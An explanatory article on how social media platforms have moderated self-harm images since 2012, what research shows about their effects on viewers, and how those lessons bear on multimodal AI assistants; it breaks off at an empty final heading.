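# What social media moderation of self-harm content teaches the design of multimodal assistants

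## Self-harm content, the measures platforms use, and how an assistant differs from a feed

Anyone struggling with self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or worried about someone who is, can find a free and confidential local helpline through Find A Helpline. The directory covers more than 150 countries, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention recommends it in *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now*.

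Self-harm content is writing, pictures or video that shows, describes, encourages or discusses deliberate harm to oneself. People post it for very different reasons, and for more than a decade large social media companies have been working out what to take down, what to cover, and what to leave up but stop promoting. People can now send the same pictures to a multimodal assistant, an AI model that takes images as well as text and replies in conversation. Much of social media moderation is meant to protect strangers who come across a picture they did not ask for. A private conversation with an assistant usually involves no such strangers, so it is an open question how much of that practice applies there.

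### What counts as self-harm

Clinicians define self-harm by the act, regardless of motive. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) gives this definition in *Terms used in this guideline*: "intentional self-poisoning or injury irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". Dyson, Hartling and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use*, define deliberate self-harm in nearly the same terms but restrict it to non-fatal acts. A suicide attempt, by contrast, requires an intent to die. An attempt that someone survives is self-harm under the NICE definition, but much self-harm involves no wish to die. Self-harm is still serious without suicidal intent, and Bye, Trevillion and colleagues (2026), in *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media*, call self-harm a strong risk factor for suicide.

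A photograph of an injury cannot show whether the person wanted to die. Two people with identical wounds may have had opposite intentions, and they can be distinguished only by what they say or said earlier.

Companies and regulators use the term "self-harm" differently from clinicians. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines self-injury as "the intentional and direct injuring of the body", which fits self-poisoning badly. *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), from the UK online safety regulator Ofcom, includes the motive in its definition, describing self-harm as hurting oneself as a way of dealing with very difficult feelings, memories or situations. The self-harm label in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a classifier that developers use to screen text and images, also covers suicide and eating disorders. One company's count of "self-harm content"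 can therefore include things that another company counts separately.

### Kinds of content

Platforms' published rules classify posts mostly by their possible effect on viewers, and only partly by what they show. Classifying by subject alone would group a charity's advice page on self-harm with a dare to self-harm.

Encouragement is the widest category. Ofcom counts content as encouraging self-harm if it could persuade others to contemplate it or make them more likely to attempt it, even if the person posting did not intend that. Posts that glamorise or normalise self-harm fall under a related term, "promotes". British criminal law is narrower, because the offence covers only serious self-harm and requires an intention to encourage or assist it. The government made this a priority offence in December 2025, as Ofcom's *Statement new priority offences serious self harm and cyberflashing* records,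 so platforms have specific duties towards it. Meta's review teams internally separate content that encourages others from content that only speaks "positively" about an eating disorder, according to *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation. Meta removes both, but only encouragement earns the account a strike, a formal penalty.

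Instructions are descriptions of a method that someone could copy. Ofcom counts even very short descriptions, again regardless of intention. So a person's account of their own experience becomes instructional once it contains enough detail, even if its tone is sad or regretful.

Graphic content is an image or video that shows fresh wounds or the act of self-harm. The rules differ on whether context matters. Meta's current policy, *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, excludes graphic self-injury "regardless of context". Ofcom's examples refer to pictures of wounds "presented without appropriate context", so a picture with appropriate context may be allowed. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* also bars graphic images, but sufficiently blurred ones may be acceptable.

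In an admission post, a person discloses their own self-harm without encouraging it in others. Meta describes admissions as "written or verbal", so its category covers disclosures in words. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's internal guidelines allow an admission only if no graphic self-injury imagery accompanies it. But someone may disclose by posting a photograph of the injury, perhaps because the distress is hard to put into words, as Bye and colleagues report from earlier research. The photograph is then both graphic content and an admission, and Meta's rule gives priority to protecting people who might see it. The same conflict arises whenever an injured person sends an assistant such a photograph, but the need to protect other viewers mostly doesn't apply there.

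Recovery posts describe getting better, or trying to. For eating disorders, Meta's reviewers look for a clear statement that the person has healed or is healing. Ofcom is warier of the recovery label. It wants children to be able to find recovery material, but warns that a detailed record of someone's recovery can work as instructions, and that hostile users sometimes fill the comments under a sincere post with harmful content.

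Healed scars need their own category because they can be the subject of a picture or just happen to be in it. Ofcom does not treat a photograph as harmful if it shows healed scars but is about something else. When a post shows old injuries in the context of self-injury, suicide or recovery, Meta puts the picture behind a cover and limits it to adults. A detector trained to find scars would not distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the post is about.

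Fiction and drawings differ from other self-harm content only in format. A cartoon can be an admission of self-harm, encouragement or a recovery story. Ofcom applies the same definition to poems, paintings, fan fiction and synthetic images as to other content. Meta removes memes and illustrations that encourage self-harm. YouTube gives more latitude, treating dramatised or artistic content as a possible reason to keep a video up, with or without restrictions. Some of the images that Bye and colleagues set out to analyse consisted entirely of words.

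These kinds overlap, and a caption or hashtag can move a post from one to another. Ofcom notes that a picture that doesn't meet its definition on its own may meet it once a moderator considers the accompanying hashtags or song.

### Four measures, and whom they protect

Removal means taking a post down so that nobody can see it. This protects viewers and may spare the poster some cruel comments, but it also ends the conversation the poster started.

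A sensitivity screen is a blur or cover over an image that the viewer can tap away. It too protects viewers, by letting them choose whether to look, and the poster loses less because the post stays up and keeps its audience.

An interstitial is a page or notice shown before the content a person asked for. TikTok (2021) described one that appears before certain search results, with a "Show results" button for people who want to continue. The interstitial protects the person searching, who may be curious or may be in trouble, so platforms often use it to show a help message that points to a helpline or other support.

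Recommendation suppression leaves a post up but keeps it out of feeds, search results and suggestions. Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) describe such content as "still allowed on our platforms" but excluded from the places where the company recommends content. This measure comes closest to protecting both the person who posts and the people who might see the post. Instagram's *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* argues that leaving the post up gives friends and family the chance to reach out, while suppressing it makes people who were not looking for it less likely to find it.

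Platforms can combine these measures. For instance, TikTok places opt-in screens over videos that are also ineligible for recommendation. Meta also restricts content by age. According to its *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content*, the company hides posts in which people describe their own self-harm outside a recovery context from under-18s, even those who follow the account. This amounts to removal for teenagers but doesn't change what adult followers see.

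The poster and the viewers of a single livestream can need different things. When someone on a livestream says that they intend to attempt suicide, Meta follows expert advice to keep the stream running as long as possible, so that a friend or relative has time to call for help. If the threat turns into an attempt, Meta stops the stream to protect viewers. A viewer's needs can also change from day to day. Mosseri (2019), writing as head of Instagram in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe*, said young people had told him that the same image might help someone one day and trigger them the next.

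### What changes when the recipient is an assistant

Most of the measures platforms use lose their purpose when someone sends an image to an assistant because, unlike a post, the image usually has no viewers other than the sender. Blurring a photograph does not protect the person who took it a minute ago, and there is no feed to keep it out of. Deleting it from the chat would only erase a disclosure from what may be the one place where the person has made it. Other people may still see the image, though, because users can share the conversation and OpenAI suggests that developers may use its classifier's flags to route a request for review.

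The assistant also has to answer, whereas a platform can act on a post without contacting the person who wrote it, and often should do nothing. Even an assistant's refusal is a reply, and it reaches someone who may just have shown an injury for the first time. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely and usefully, therefore does more harm here than when the question is about household chemicals, for example.

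Researchers who test these models have begun to treat the picture and the question as a pair. A trivial question about a haircut, such as "does this look all right to you?", becomes urgent when the photograph shows a wound instead. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) introduces Uni-SafeBench, a safety benchmark that distinguishes pairs in which the image, the question, or both are harmful. It has a further class for questions that sound benign and imply harm only in combination with the image. *SafeRI* (2026) uses the term "multimodal situational safety" for a model's ability to adapt its response to risks that depend on what the picture shows.

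The scheme is useful, but its vocabulary comes from content moderation and suits self-harm poorly in one respect. It labels a picture of an injury an "unsafe image", which implies that the picture is the hazard. When the sender is the injured person, the picture is evidence that they need help, and a system that learns to disengage when it sees an unsafe image will disengage from someone who needs help.

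An assistant also has more context than a moderator, who must judge a post from its content, its caption and perhaps something about the account. The assistant has the earlier conversation and, in some products, a memory of previous ones. If someone uploads a picture of a scar after talking for an hour about a bad week, that conversation provides context a hashtag could not. The assistant can also ask whose injury it is and when it happened, which a moderator working through a queue generally cannot do. The drawback of memory is that a disclosure made on one bad night may affect replies months later, when the same person wants help with a job application.

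Finally, an assistant can describe images and, in many products, create or edit them, so it can produce self-harm content as well as receive it. Uni-SafeBench includes a task in which the user supplies a benign picture and an instruction to turn it into a harmful one. An accurate description of a graphic photograph can itself be graphic. Of the kinds of content set out above, encouragement and instructions are mainly things an assistant must not produce, while admissions, recovery stories and healed scars are mainly things it receives. Graphic content can be either. OpenAI scores a user's input and the model's output separately, and warns developers that a refusal or other safety-aware response can trigger a flag merely because it discusses the harmful subject. A filter that blocked every flagged output could therefore suppress supportive replies.

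### Who sends such images

The person who posts a picture of self-harm on a platform is often the person in it, but an assistant cannot assume this about a user who shares one. The NICE guideline on self-harm is for health and social care workers and staff in schools, charities and the criminal justice system, as well as people who use self-harm services and their families and carers. Any of them might have reason to show an assistant such a picture.

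The injured person may want to know whether a wound needs treatment, or may want somebody to know about it. They may also be a child. A single photograph can involve self-harm, graphic content and a request to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says that the company guides its model to take extra care with teenagers over all three.

A worried parent or friend may send a picture they took or a screenshot of a young person's post. They are asking about someone else, who has probably not agreed to the image being shared. They mostly need advice on how to start a conversation and where to get help, and may be asking less about the injury itself.

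Clinicians ask about wound care or want help with notes and teaching material. They need plain detail that would be wrong to give most other people, and an assistant usually has only their word that they are clinicians.

Content moderators, and the developers who build tools for them, send an assistant self-harm images in bulk and want a label or short description of each. A reply full of sympathy and helpline numbers is unhelpful to them, although their work exposes them to more of this material than almost anyone else sees.

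Some people send a photograph that shows old scars while asking about something else, such as whether a jacket fits or what is eating their tomato plants. In Ofcom's terms the scarring is incidental, and the person has not disclosed self-harm or asked about the scars.

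## What seeing self-harm images does to viewers

Protecting viewers from self-harm images makes sense only if seeing them does harm, and there is good reason to think it sometimes does. Researchers know much less about how often this happens, and whether the images cause self-harm or mostly reach people who were already likely to harm themselves.

### How an image might lead to self-harm

Several of the proposed explanations come from research on suicide clusters and have been tested little on self-harm images. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies and found that only two had looked for evidence of contagion. Most of the evidence is what viewers report about themselves.

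Normalisation means coming to see a behaviour as more common or more ordinary than it is. Someone who follows a dozen accounts about self-harm sees it every day, even if hardly anyone they know does it. For *The influence of online images on self-harm*, Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017) interviewed 21 people in Wales aged 16 to 24 who had self-harmed. A 19-year-old woman had kept her self-harm secret from everyone offline. The people she talked to online supported her and treated self-harm as no stranger than making a morning cup of tea, but her injuries became more serious. Repeated viewing may also weaken the disgust that protects some people from hurting themselves, a process psychologists call habituation.

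Imitation can affect whether someone self-harms at all, or only how they do it. Most of Jacob and colleagues' interviewees were already self-harming when they went looking online, so they mainly picked up new ways of doing it. Some, though, said they had come across self-harm content while searching for help with distress, and that this played a part in how they started. Text can pass on methods too. One interviewee in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) said that written descriptions had given them ideas they would not have had otherwise.

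An earlier review from the same group, *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2021), describes a German study that found no clustering in time among self-injury pictures on Instagram, as one might expect if images spread self-harm by imitation. Another study found no rise in emergency department visits among children in Ontario after publicity about a video by a young person who had died by suicide. Both are weak evidence against imitation, because a picture stays searchable long after someone posts it, a viewer who imitates the self-harm may never post anything, and much self-harm never reaches a hospital.

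Competition over severity came up in all three studies in that review that asked users about their own reactions. Viewers compared their injuries with those in the pictures and felt that they had failed, or that they did not count as people who really self-harm. In the German study, pictures of wounds drew about twice as many comments as other pictures, and more severe injuries drew even more. Most of the comments were neutral or kind, but if worse injuries attract more sympathy, even well-meant comments may encourage people to injure themselves more severely.

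An image may also trigger an urge in someone who already self-harms. Nearly three quarters of Jacob and colleagues' interviewees said images were their main reason for going online in connection with self-harm, and they described a strong physical reaction to them. The pictures brought back memories of their own self-harm or helped them imagine someone else's. In one study that Marchant and colleagues reviewed, participants said pictures had little effect on them when they felt well but strengthened the urge when they had already decided to self-harm.

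The urge to self-harm may arise partly through mental images. In *Self-harm-related mental imagery* (2024), Susi, Stewart and colleagues questioned 55 patients aged 14 to 24 in English mental health services, all of whom had self-harmed in the previous two months. All but one had experienced mental images of self-harm in that time, and 45 of the 51 who answered said their most significant image had made them more likely to self-harm. In one theory of suicidal behaviour, such images are a kind of rehearsal that helps turn a thought into an act.

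Thirty-two of the 55 patients (58%) said that self-harm content on social media had prompted mental images, and 22 (40%) said that it had led them to self-harm. Slightly more patients reported each of these effects from dreams. The patients had all self-harmed recently, so these percentages are a poor guide to viewers in general. An assistant's vivid description of an injury could conceivably prompt a mental image too, though nobody in these studies tested that. Answering questions about the images did not measurably lower the patients' mood, which averaged 51.6 out of 100 beforehand and 50.6 afterwards.

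### Relief and feeling less alone

Some people say the same kinds of pictures help them. In the studies that Marchant and colleagues reviewed in 2021, viewers described feeling calmer or less alone, and some said that seeing severe injuries had put them off self-harm. Several had found support or sympathy only online.

Such accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they describe how people felt shortly afterwards. Relief could also keep someone returning to material that makes them worse over time. The reviewers compare this with *13 Reasons Why*, a television drama that depicted a character's suicide. Some viewers reported that the series had helped them, but other researchers found that adolescent suicide rates rose after its release. A few people can therefore sincerely report benefits from material that harms the audience as a whole.

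It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the images. Much of what people value is empathy, advice and the company of others who have been through the same thing, and they might get these from a conversation without images. Company also has drawbacks. Keeping an account about recovery made one participant in Marchant and colleagues' 2026 interviews feel less alone, but it also kept mental illness at the centre of their identity and made them competitive.

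### What the two reviews found

The reviews draw on a small literature. Of the 19 studies in Marchant and colleagues' 2021 review, 12 analysed posts or websites, four examined prevention videos, and only three asked users how sharing or viewing images had affected them. Those three studies had 90 participants in total. The reviewers concluded that there was reason for concern about safety, but that some viewers might benefit.

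Susi and colleagues searched the literature three years later and kept only studies with data on responses to images. All 15 studies reported harm and nine also reported benefit, so the researchers concluded that harm predominated. But a study can report harm even if only some of its participants describe any, and the balance within individual studies is often closer. In one analysis of 89 message-board posts about self-injury photographs, 52% called the pictures unhelpful and 45% called them helpful. In a study of self-injury forum users, 25% of statements described a bad effect and 40% a good one.

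People in that forum study who had stopped self-harming, or had a long history of it, were twice as likely to report a good influence. Those who were newer to self-harm, or were currently doing it often, were more negative. The pictures may therefore be most harmful to the people at most immediate risk. Forum users are also a poor sample of viewers as a whole, because people who are badly upset by the pictures have a reason to leave.

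The evidence is more consistent about which images are worst. In the 2021 review, viewers most often blamed graphic photographs of fresh or severe injuries, while some described pictures of fading scars as helpful. Viewers' reports therefore give some support to the distinction platforms draw between graphic content and healed scars.

Susi and colleagues judged that none of the 15 studies established causation, although two showed images to participants in experiments. Most of the others collected data only once and relied on people's memories of what they had seen and how it had affected them. Studies of online comments also leave out everyone who looked at a picture without commenting.

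### Two surveys, and why their answers differ

Two much larger surveys have since asked people directly whether self-harm content led them to self-harm. Marchant and colleagues ran the British one in spring 2022, and 5,021 respondents with a history of self-harm answered the question. 3,806 (75.8%) said they had self-harmed more severely as a result of seeing such content online, and 3,858 (76.8%) said they had self-harmed in the same way as they saw, or a very similar way. The published paper swaps these two percentages.

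Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2025), in *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, adapted the British questionnaire and used it in early 2024. They asked 556 people who had seen self-harm or suicide content and had themselves self-harmed whether they had self-harmed because of what they saw, and 91 said yes. The paper gives this as 16.9%, which implies that about 18 of the 556 did not answer.

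| | Marchant and colleagues | Robinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Self-harm research register and social media campaigns | Mainly market research panels, with quotas |
| Respondents | 5,294 | 3,549 |
| Average age | 18.9 | 43.6 |
| Had seen such content | All, because the team excluded anyone who had not | 52% |
| Had self-harmed | 95% | 30% of those who had seen the content |
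| Asked whether content had led them to | Self-harm more severely | Self-harm |
| Answered yes | 75.8% | 16.9% |

The gap probably comes from differences in which people with a history of self-harm took part in each study. The British team recruited through social media and a register of volunteers for self-harm research, and did not pay survey respondents. People who answer such an invitation are likely to have been more deeply involved with self-harm, and with content about it, than members of a market research panel who have self-harmed at some point. The high proportion of British respondents who had self-harmed (95%) can't directly explain the gap, because both teams calculated the percentages being compared only among people with that history.

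Neither sample is nationally representative. Fewer than 5% of the British respondents were men or boys, and the Australian team deliberately recruited additional young people, including migrants and LGBTQIA+ people.

Age explains part of the gap. More than nine in ten British respondents were under 25, whereas the Australians over 25 were 51 on average. A 51-year-old who self-harmed only as a teenager did so by the early 1990s, before social media could have influenced them. Robinson and colleagues found that the odds of answering yes were about four times higher among people aged 15 to 25 than among older adults.

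Even so, age alone does not explain the gap between the Australian and British figures. The Australian results do not include a separate percentage for young people. By a rough calculation from the overall figure of 16.9% and the fourfold difference in odds, it could not be much above 45%, whatever the mix of ages. If half the respondents were young, it would be about a quarter. Both estimates are far below the British figure of three quarters.

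The surveys also word their questions differently. Someone who would have self-harmed that evening anyway, but did so more severely after looking at pictures, could truthfully say yes in the British survey and no in the Australian one. When asked about mood, 35% of British respondents said that seeing or sharing the content worsened it, while 63% of Australian respondents said that seeing it did. But 53% of the British respondents said the effect depended on their emotions at the time, and the Australian results include no such category. The difference between 35% and 63% therefore doesn't by itself show that the content was harder on Australians.

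The British survey is good evidence that many young people who self-harm, and who volunteer for research about it, believe that online content has made their self-harm worse. It does not show that three quarters of viewers, or even of viewers who self-harm, come to harm. The Australian data allow a broader estimate. The 91 people who answered yes were 5% of all the respondents who had seen such content. That is a small share, but on a large platform it would still mean a great many people. Both teams asked about content in general, including text, so neither figure is specific to images. Both also relied on respondents to judge what they would have done if they had never seen the content.

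### Following people over time

Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show whether viewing raises the risk of self-harm or whether people at higher risk view more. Researchers can learn more about this by surveying the same people more than once.

Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. According to a later review, *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, the participants were aged 18 to 29 and 43% had seen self-harm content on Instagram. Those who had seen such content reported more self-harm and suicidal thoughts, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to similar material from other sources. Exposure also predicted self-harm and suicidality a month later.

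Susi and colleagues note that this was true of both deliberate and accidental exposure. The finding counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people who intend to self-harm go looking for pictures first. But people already at risk could still be more likely to see the pictures by accident. Robinson and colleagues point out that algorithms are more likely to suggest this content to people who have searched for it before, even if they were looking for help.

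Arendt and Romer qualified their findings. Romer told Chief Healthcare Executive, in *Images of Self-Harm on Instagram Can Lead to Similar Behavior*, that whether or not the posts instigate self-harm on their own, they reach vulnerable young people. In a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Romer was research director, Arendt said that less graphic posts needed more research and might help some people.

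A larger study, *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026), covers a full year. It analysed two surveys of the same 2,197 Americans, who were aged 13 to 22 when they joined the project. Both surveys included questions about websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme ways of losing weight. The researchers looked at who reported self-injury in the later survey, leaving out anyone who had reported it in the earlier one. They adjusted for earlier depression, anxiety and other differences between participants.

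| Reported seeing such websites | Odds of later self-injury, relative to "never" (95% confidence interval) | Predicted probability of self-injury |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 10.2% |
| Earlier survey only | 1.68 (0.90 to 3.13) | 15.9% |
| Later survey only | 2.32 (1.30 to 4.15) | 20.6% |
| Both surveys | 3.14 (2.05 to 4.80) | 25.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so comparing odds makes the difference look larger than comparing probabilities does. Here, tripled odds correspond to about two and a half times the probability.

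The result for people whose exposure had stopped is not statistically significant, but the group was small, with only 176 members even before the exclusions, and the confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to tripled odds. The study therefore gives no firm basis for telling parents that the risk disappears once the viewing stops.

Exposure may not have come before self-injury, despite the study's design. The later report of exposure came from the same survey as the report of self-injury, so some participants may have begun to self-injure and then looked for the websites. Mitchell and colleagues also asked only about self-injury in the previous two weeks, so they excluded people who had self-injured very recently but not everyone with a history of it.

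Persistent exposure may be more a sign of distress than a cause of it. Young people who had visited the websites for privacy, or because they knew nobody offline who could answer their questions, had two to three times the odds of reporting exposure again a year later. Those who had come across a website by accident were much less likely to report it again. Isolation could lead someone both to these websites and to self-injury, and adjusting for scores on a short questionnaire about depression and anxiety would not fully remove its influence.

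Some of the results fit this explanation better than imitation. Persistent exposure to websites encouraging suicide had no significant association with later suicidal thoughts, but it was associated with five times the odds of self-injury. Persistent exposure to websites about extreme weight loss was also associated with self-injury. If people were mainly copying what they saw, their behaviour should match the content of the websites more closely. Imitation may still play a part, since exposure to self-injury websites did predict self-injury.

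Mitchell and colleagues asked about websites that participants themselves thought encouraged harm, and did not measure exposure to images. They gave no examples and did not say whether social media counted. A website that encourages people to hurt themselves is also an extreme case, and its effects may differ from those of a photograph with no such message.

Surveys a year apart can miss changes within an evening, so some researchers question people several times a day. Thai, Dreier and Hamilton (2026), in *Emotional Responses to Social Media and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury Among Adolescents*, questioned 80 American teenagers this way for eight weeks. On days when a teenager reacted more negatively than usual to social media, they had stronger urges to self-injure and were more likely to do so. The difference in urges was small. A reaction ten points worse than usual on a 0-to-24 scale went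 with an urge 3.7 points stronger on a 0-to-100 scale. Pleasant reactions made no measurable difference from day to day.

The teenagers answered questions about self-injury only in the evening, so the researchers cannot tell whether the bad reaction or the urge came first. This analysis also did not cover what the teenagers had seen. Earlier studies led by Hamilton did look at self-harm content. According to Thai and colleagues' summary, they found that viewing it was associated with weekly urges and self-injury. These studies linked viewing and self-harm over a much shorter period than annual surveys can, but either could still have led to the other.

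### What would establish cause

Researchers could not ethically show graphic injuries to a random half of a group of distressed teenagers for months. Randomly reducing exposure is easier to defend. A platform that planned to recommend less self-harm content could introduce the change for a random half of its users first, then compare self-harm, distress and help-seeking in the two halves. Because chance would decide who saw less, earlier distress could not explain a difference between the halves. Researchers could make a similar but less convincing comparison if a company changed its system in one country before another, since countries differ in other ways.

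Such a trial would need to record what people actually saw, because memory is unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using data from people's devices and asking questions more often. The trial would also need to follow people long enough to tell brief relief from lasting benefit. It would have to count self-harm that never reaches a hospital, and for this Marchant and colleagues proposed in 2021 using surveys or health records from several settings, including general practice.

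The hardest part of studying these effects may be deciding what counts as self-harm content. Scherr argues in *Social media, self-harm, and suicide* that findings about audiences are scattered because the content has no clear definition, and proposes dividing it into explicit, implicit and ambivalent material. A trial that grouped photographs of fresh wounds, sad drawings and recovery stories together might find no average effect, even if the photographs harmed viewers and the stories helped them.

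## Removal: which posts the rules forbid, 2012 to 2026

Platforms have had to write their rules without a trial of that kind. The first rules, in 2012, forbade posts that encouraged self-harm. In 2019 Instagram and Facebook also banned graphic pictures, regardless of the poster's intent, and later that year they extended the ban to drawings and fiction. Since then Meta, which owns both, has mostly tightened the rules on who may see the self-harm content it still allows.

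### 2012: encouragement

On 23 February 2012, Tumblr, a blogging site where users can repost one another's pictures, announced its ban on blogs promoting eating disorders and other self-harm. According to Time's *Tumblr Bans Pro-Eating Disorder and Other Self-Harm Blogs*, its staff had considered leaving the blogs up with a warning and helpline details, but chose a ban as a statement against the ideas in them. They justified it on moral grounds, saying that people sometimes used Tumblr "for things that are just wrong".

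Tumblr's 2012 rule covered only content that "actively promotes or glorifies" self-harm. Recommending a technique broke the rule, but a tasteless joke did not, according to the text in The Next Web's *Tumblr bans self-harm blogs that glorify anorexia, bulimia and self-mutilation* (2012). Tumblr called online conversation about self-harm "incredibly important" and said it wanted the rule to apply only to blogs that had begun promoting it. It gave the owners of those blogs a grace period to edit or download their posts, and planned to show help messages to people who searched for related tags.

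Many users doubted that Tumblr could find that line. Hartsough, in *Tumblr Censors Self-Harm Blogs*, counted over 25,000 responses to the announcement and described a fear that the site would become hostile to people who used it, often anonymously, to work through their struggles. In a post quoted by Fox News, one user said that self-harm blogs made them feel less alone and had probably kept them alive.

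Pinterest and Instagram followed within two months. Pinterest announced its rule on 23 March, according to PR News' *Pinterest Listens to Users, Changes Terms of Service*, in an update that was mostly about who could sell users' content. The rule barred only pins that "explicitly encourage self-harm or self-abuse", as CMSWire quoted it. Tumblr had given people time to edit, but Instagram said in April that it would disable without warning any account that urged others to hurt themselves. The Next Web (April 2012) reported that the rule exempted accounts about recovery and open discussion.

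As worded, none of these rules covered a photograph of a fresh injury with a caption asking for help.

### 2017: Facebook's case for leaving posts up

In 2017 The Guardian published extracts from more than 100 documents that it said Facebook used to train and instruct moderators. According to CBS News' *Facebook rules reportedly allow livestreaming of self-harm*, the guidance allowed these livestreams because the company did not want to "censor or punish people in distress". Experts had also told the company that someone attempting suicide was safest if they could keep streaming while they were engaging with viewers. Once nobody could help the person any longer, moderators were to remove the video because of the risk of contagion, unless it was newsworthy.

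Facebook could not confirm that the documents were authentic. But an early version of the public rules, kept in the change log of Meta's current policy, also states that experts had advised against removing live video of self-injury while relatives or the authorities still had a chance to help. The current rule ends a stream sooner, when a threat of suicide becomes an attempt. A viewer might still be able to call for help at that point, so the change protects viewers but may make it less likely that the person on camera gets help.

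Facebook applied similar reasoning to photographs. The oldest version in the log lists pictures that mainly show an unhealed injury alongside written and spoken admissions, and the company responded to all of them by offering help. A moderator who followed that rule would have treated such a photograph as an attempt to communicate.

### February 2019: graphic images

Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2017. Chapman and Zaks (2019) reported in *Instagram curbs self-harm posts after teen suicide* that she had followed accounts about depression and suicide, and that her parents named easy access to such posts as a contributing factor. Her father, Ian Russell, publicly argued that Instagram had helped to kill her. The case led to a national argument about children and social media more than three years before the inquest into her death.

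On 4 February 2019 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted in The Telegraph that the company relied heavily on users to report self-harm images and did not find enough of them before other people saw them. He promised sensitivity screens and better training for staff. *Instagram Chief Admits the Company Needs to Do Much More* (Kelleher, 2019) points out that he did so only after Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, had threatened to use the law. On 7 February, the day he met Hancock, Mosseri announced a ban.

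In *Changes We're Making to Do More to Support and Protect*, Mosseri (2019) said Instagram would no longer allow graphic images of self-harm, even those it would previously have allowed as admissions. Pictures of healed scars could stay, but Instagram would keep them out of search, hashtags and recommendations. He wrote that removing them altogether might stigmatise or isolate people who had posted them as a cry for help.

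He said Instagram had until then concentrated on helping the person who posted, because experts said that disclosure could bring them support. Now it would give more weight to other people who might see the picture. The experts Instagram consulted, including the British charity Centre for Mental Health, still thought it essential that young people had somewhere safe online to talk about self-harm. But they also advised that a graphic image could unintentionally promote self-harm, even when the person posting it was admitting to their struggles. Facebook changed its own rules on the advice of more than a dozen experts, and wrote in its change log that the risk remained even if the person was on "a path to recovery".

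This change is the best supported, because it roughly matches what viewers report about graphic photographs and fading scars, though Mosseri cited advice and no particular study. But the argument for the ban concerns only other viewers. Neither company suggested that posting the picture harmed the person in it, or that the picture was a bad way to ask for help. Facebook's older practice of answering with an offer of help is therefore the better model for a photograph that someone sends privately to an assistant.

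### October 2019: drawings, memes and fiction

On 27 October 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram had extended the ban to graphic fictional depictions, including drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics. Instagram would also remove pictures that showed no self-harm but included materials or methods associated with it. The second rule is hard to apply from a picture alone because many of the objects are ordinary household items.

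In his announcement, Mosseri explained the general conflict between protecting viewers and letting people find support, but did not say why a drawing should be as dangerous as a photograph. Facebook gave a brief reason in its change log, which was that experts had said fictional content might lead others to behave in similar ways. The evidence from viewers is weaker for drawings, because their most consistent complaint is about photographs of real wounds. Samaritans, the British suicide prevention charity, told Gizmodo at the time that data on such imagery was "limited and complex". It thought some of the content helped people and some glorified or normalised self-harm.

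According to Digital Trends' *Instagram expands ban on content related to self-harm and suicide*, Ian Russell called the October change "sincere" but wanted to be sure the company would deliver on it.

### Meta's edits since 2019

Meta's log shows a series of smaller changes, most of them restrictive. Earlier versions of the rules let newsworthy footage of a suicide stay up behind a cover, for adults only, but a later version dropped this exception. Meta also banned pictures of body modification, including tattoos and piercings, shared in the context of suicide or self-injury, because vulnerable people might find them triggering. Read literally, this ban would forbid a picture of a tattoo that someone got to cover old scars if the caption mentioned the scars, although the rules would allow a picture of the scars themselves.

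The published rules have sometimes lagged behind moderators' practice. At first the log listed covers over healed injuries only for posts about recovery. A later version extended this to posts about self-injury or suicide more generally, and Meta described that batch of edits as better reflecting its existing enforcement, not as a policy change. So someone who read the rules before the edit could not have known from them how Meta would treat their picture.

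The largest recent change, which Meta announced in January 2024, restricts what teenagers can see (Blaze Media, *Meta aims to hide suicide, eating disorders content from teens*, 2024). The current policy allows only adults to see admissions, as well as vague statements that might be suicidal, including memes about low mood.

### Three posts under Meta's rules

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of a fresh injury and writes that she is struggling and has told nobody. Before February 2019, the rules mainly forbade posts that encouraged others to self-harm. Hers didn't, so the photograph could stay up, and Facebook would have offered her help. Since then, the rules have forbidden graphic images, so Meta removes the photograph whatever the caption says. If she posts the same words without the photograph, Meta leaves them up for adults and offers her help.

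A man posts a picture of himself at the beach, with healed scars visible on his arm, and writes that he is a year into recovery. He doesn't encourage self-harm, and the picture isn't graphic. In 2018 anyone could have found it. After February 2019 his followers could still see it, but Instagram would not show it to people browsing hashtags or recommendations. Today Meta covers the picture and shows it only to adults, so a 16-year-old cousin who follows him will not see it. The rule applies because he mentions recovery. As worded, it covers only pictures that people share in the context of self-injury, suicide or recovery, so it would not apply if he had written about the weather instead.

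The third post is a drawing in which someone marks the end of a bad year by showing themselves as they were then, with an injury, beside themselves as they are now. The rules of early 2019 probably allowed it, since Mosseri presented the ban on drawings in October as new. From October it had to come down if the injury was graphic, even though the drawing was about recovery, and that is still the rule. Mosseri called this category "fictional depictions", an odd term for a drawing of something that really happened to the artist, but the label no longer makes much difference because graphic images are forbidden even if they are fictional. Meta's published policy doesn't define "graphic", so whether a pencil drawing counts depends on the reviewer, or on internal guidance that the artist cannot read.

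### How the platforms differ now

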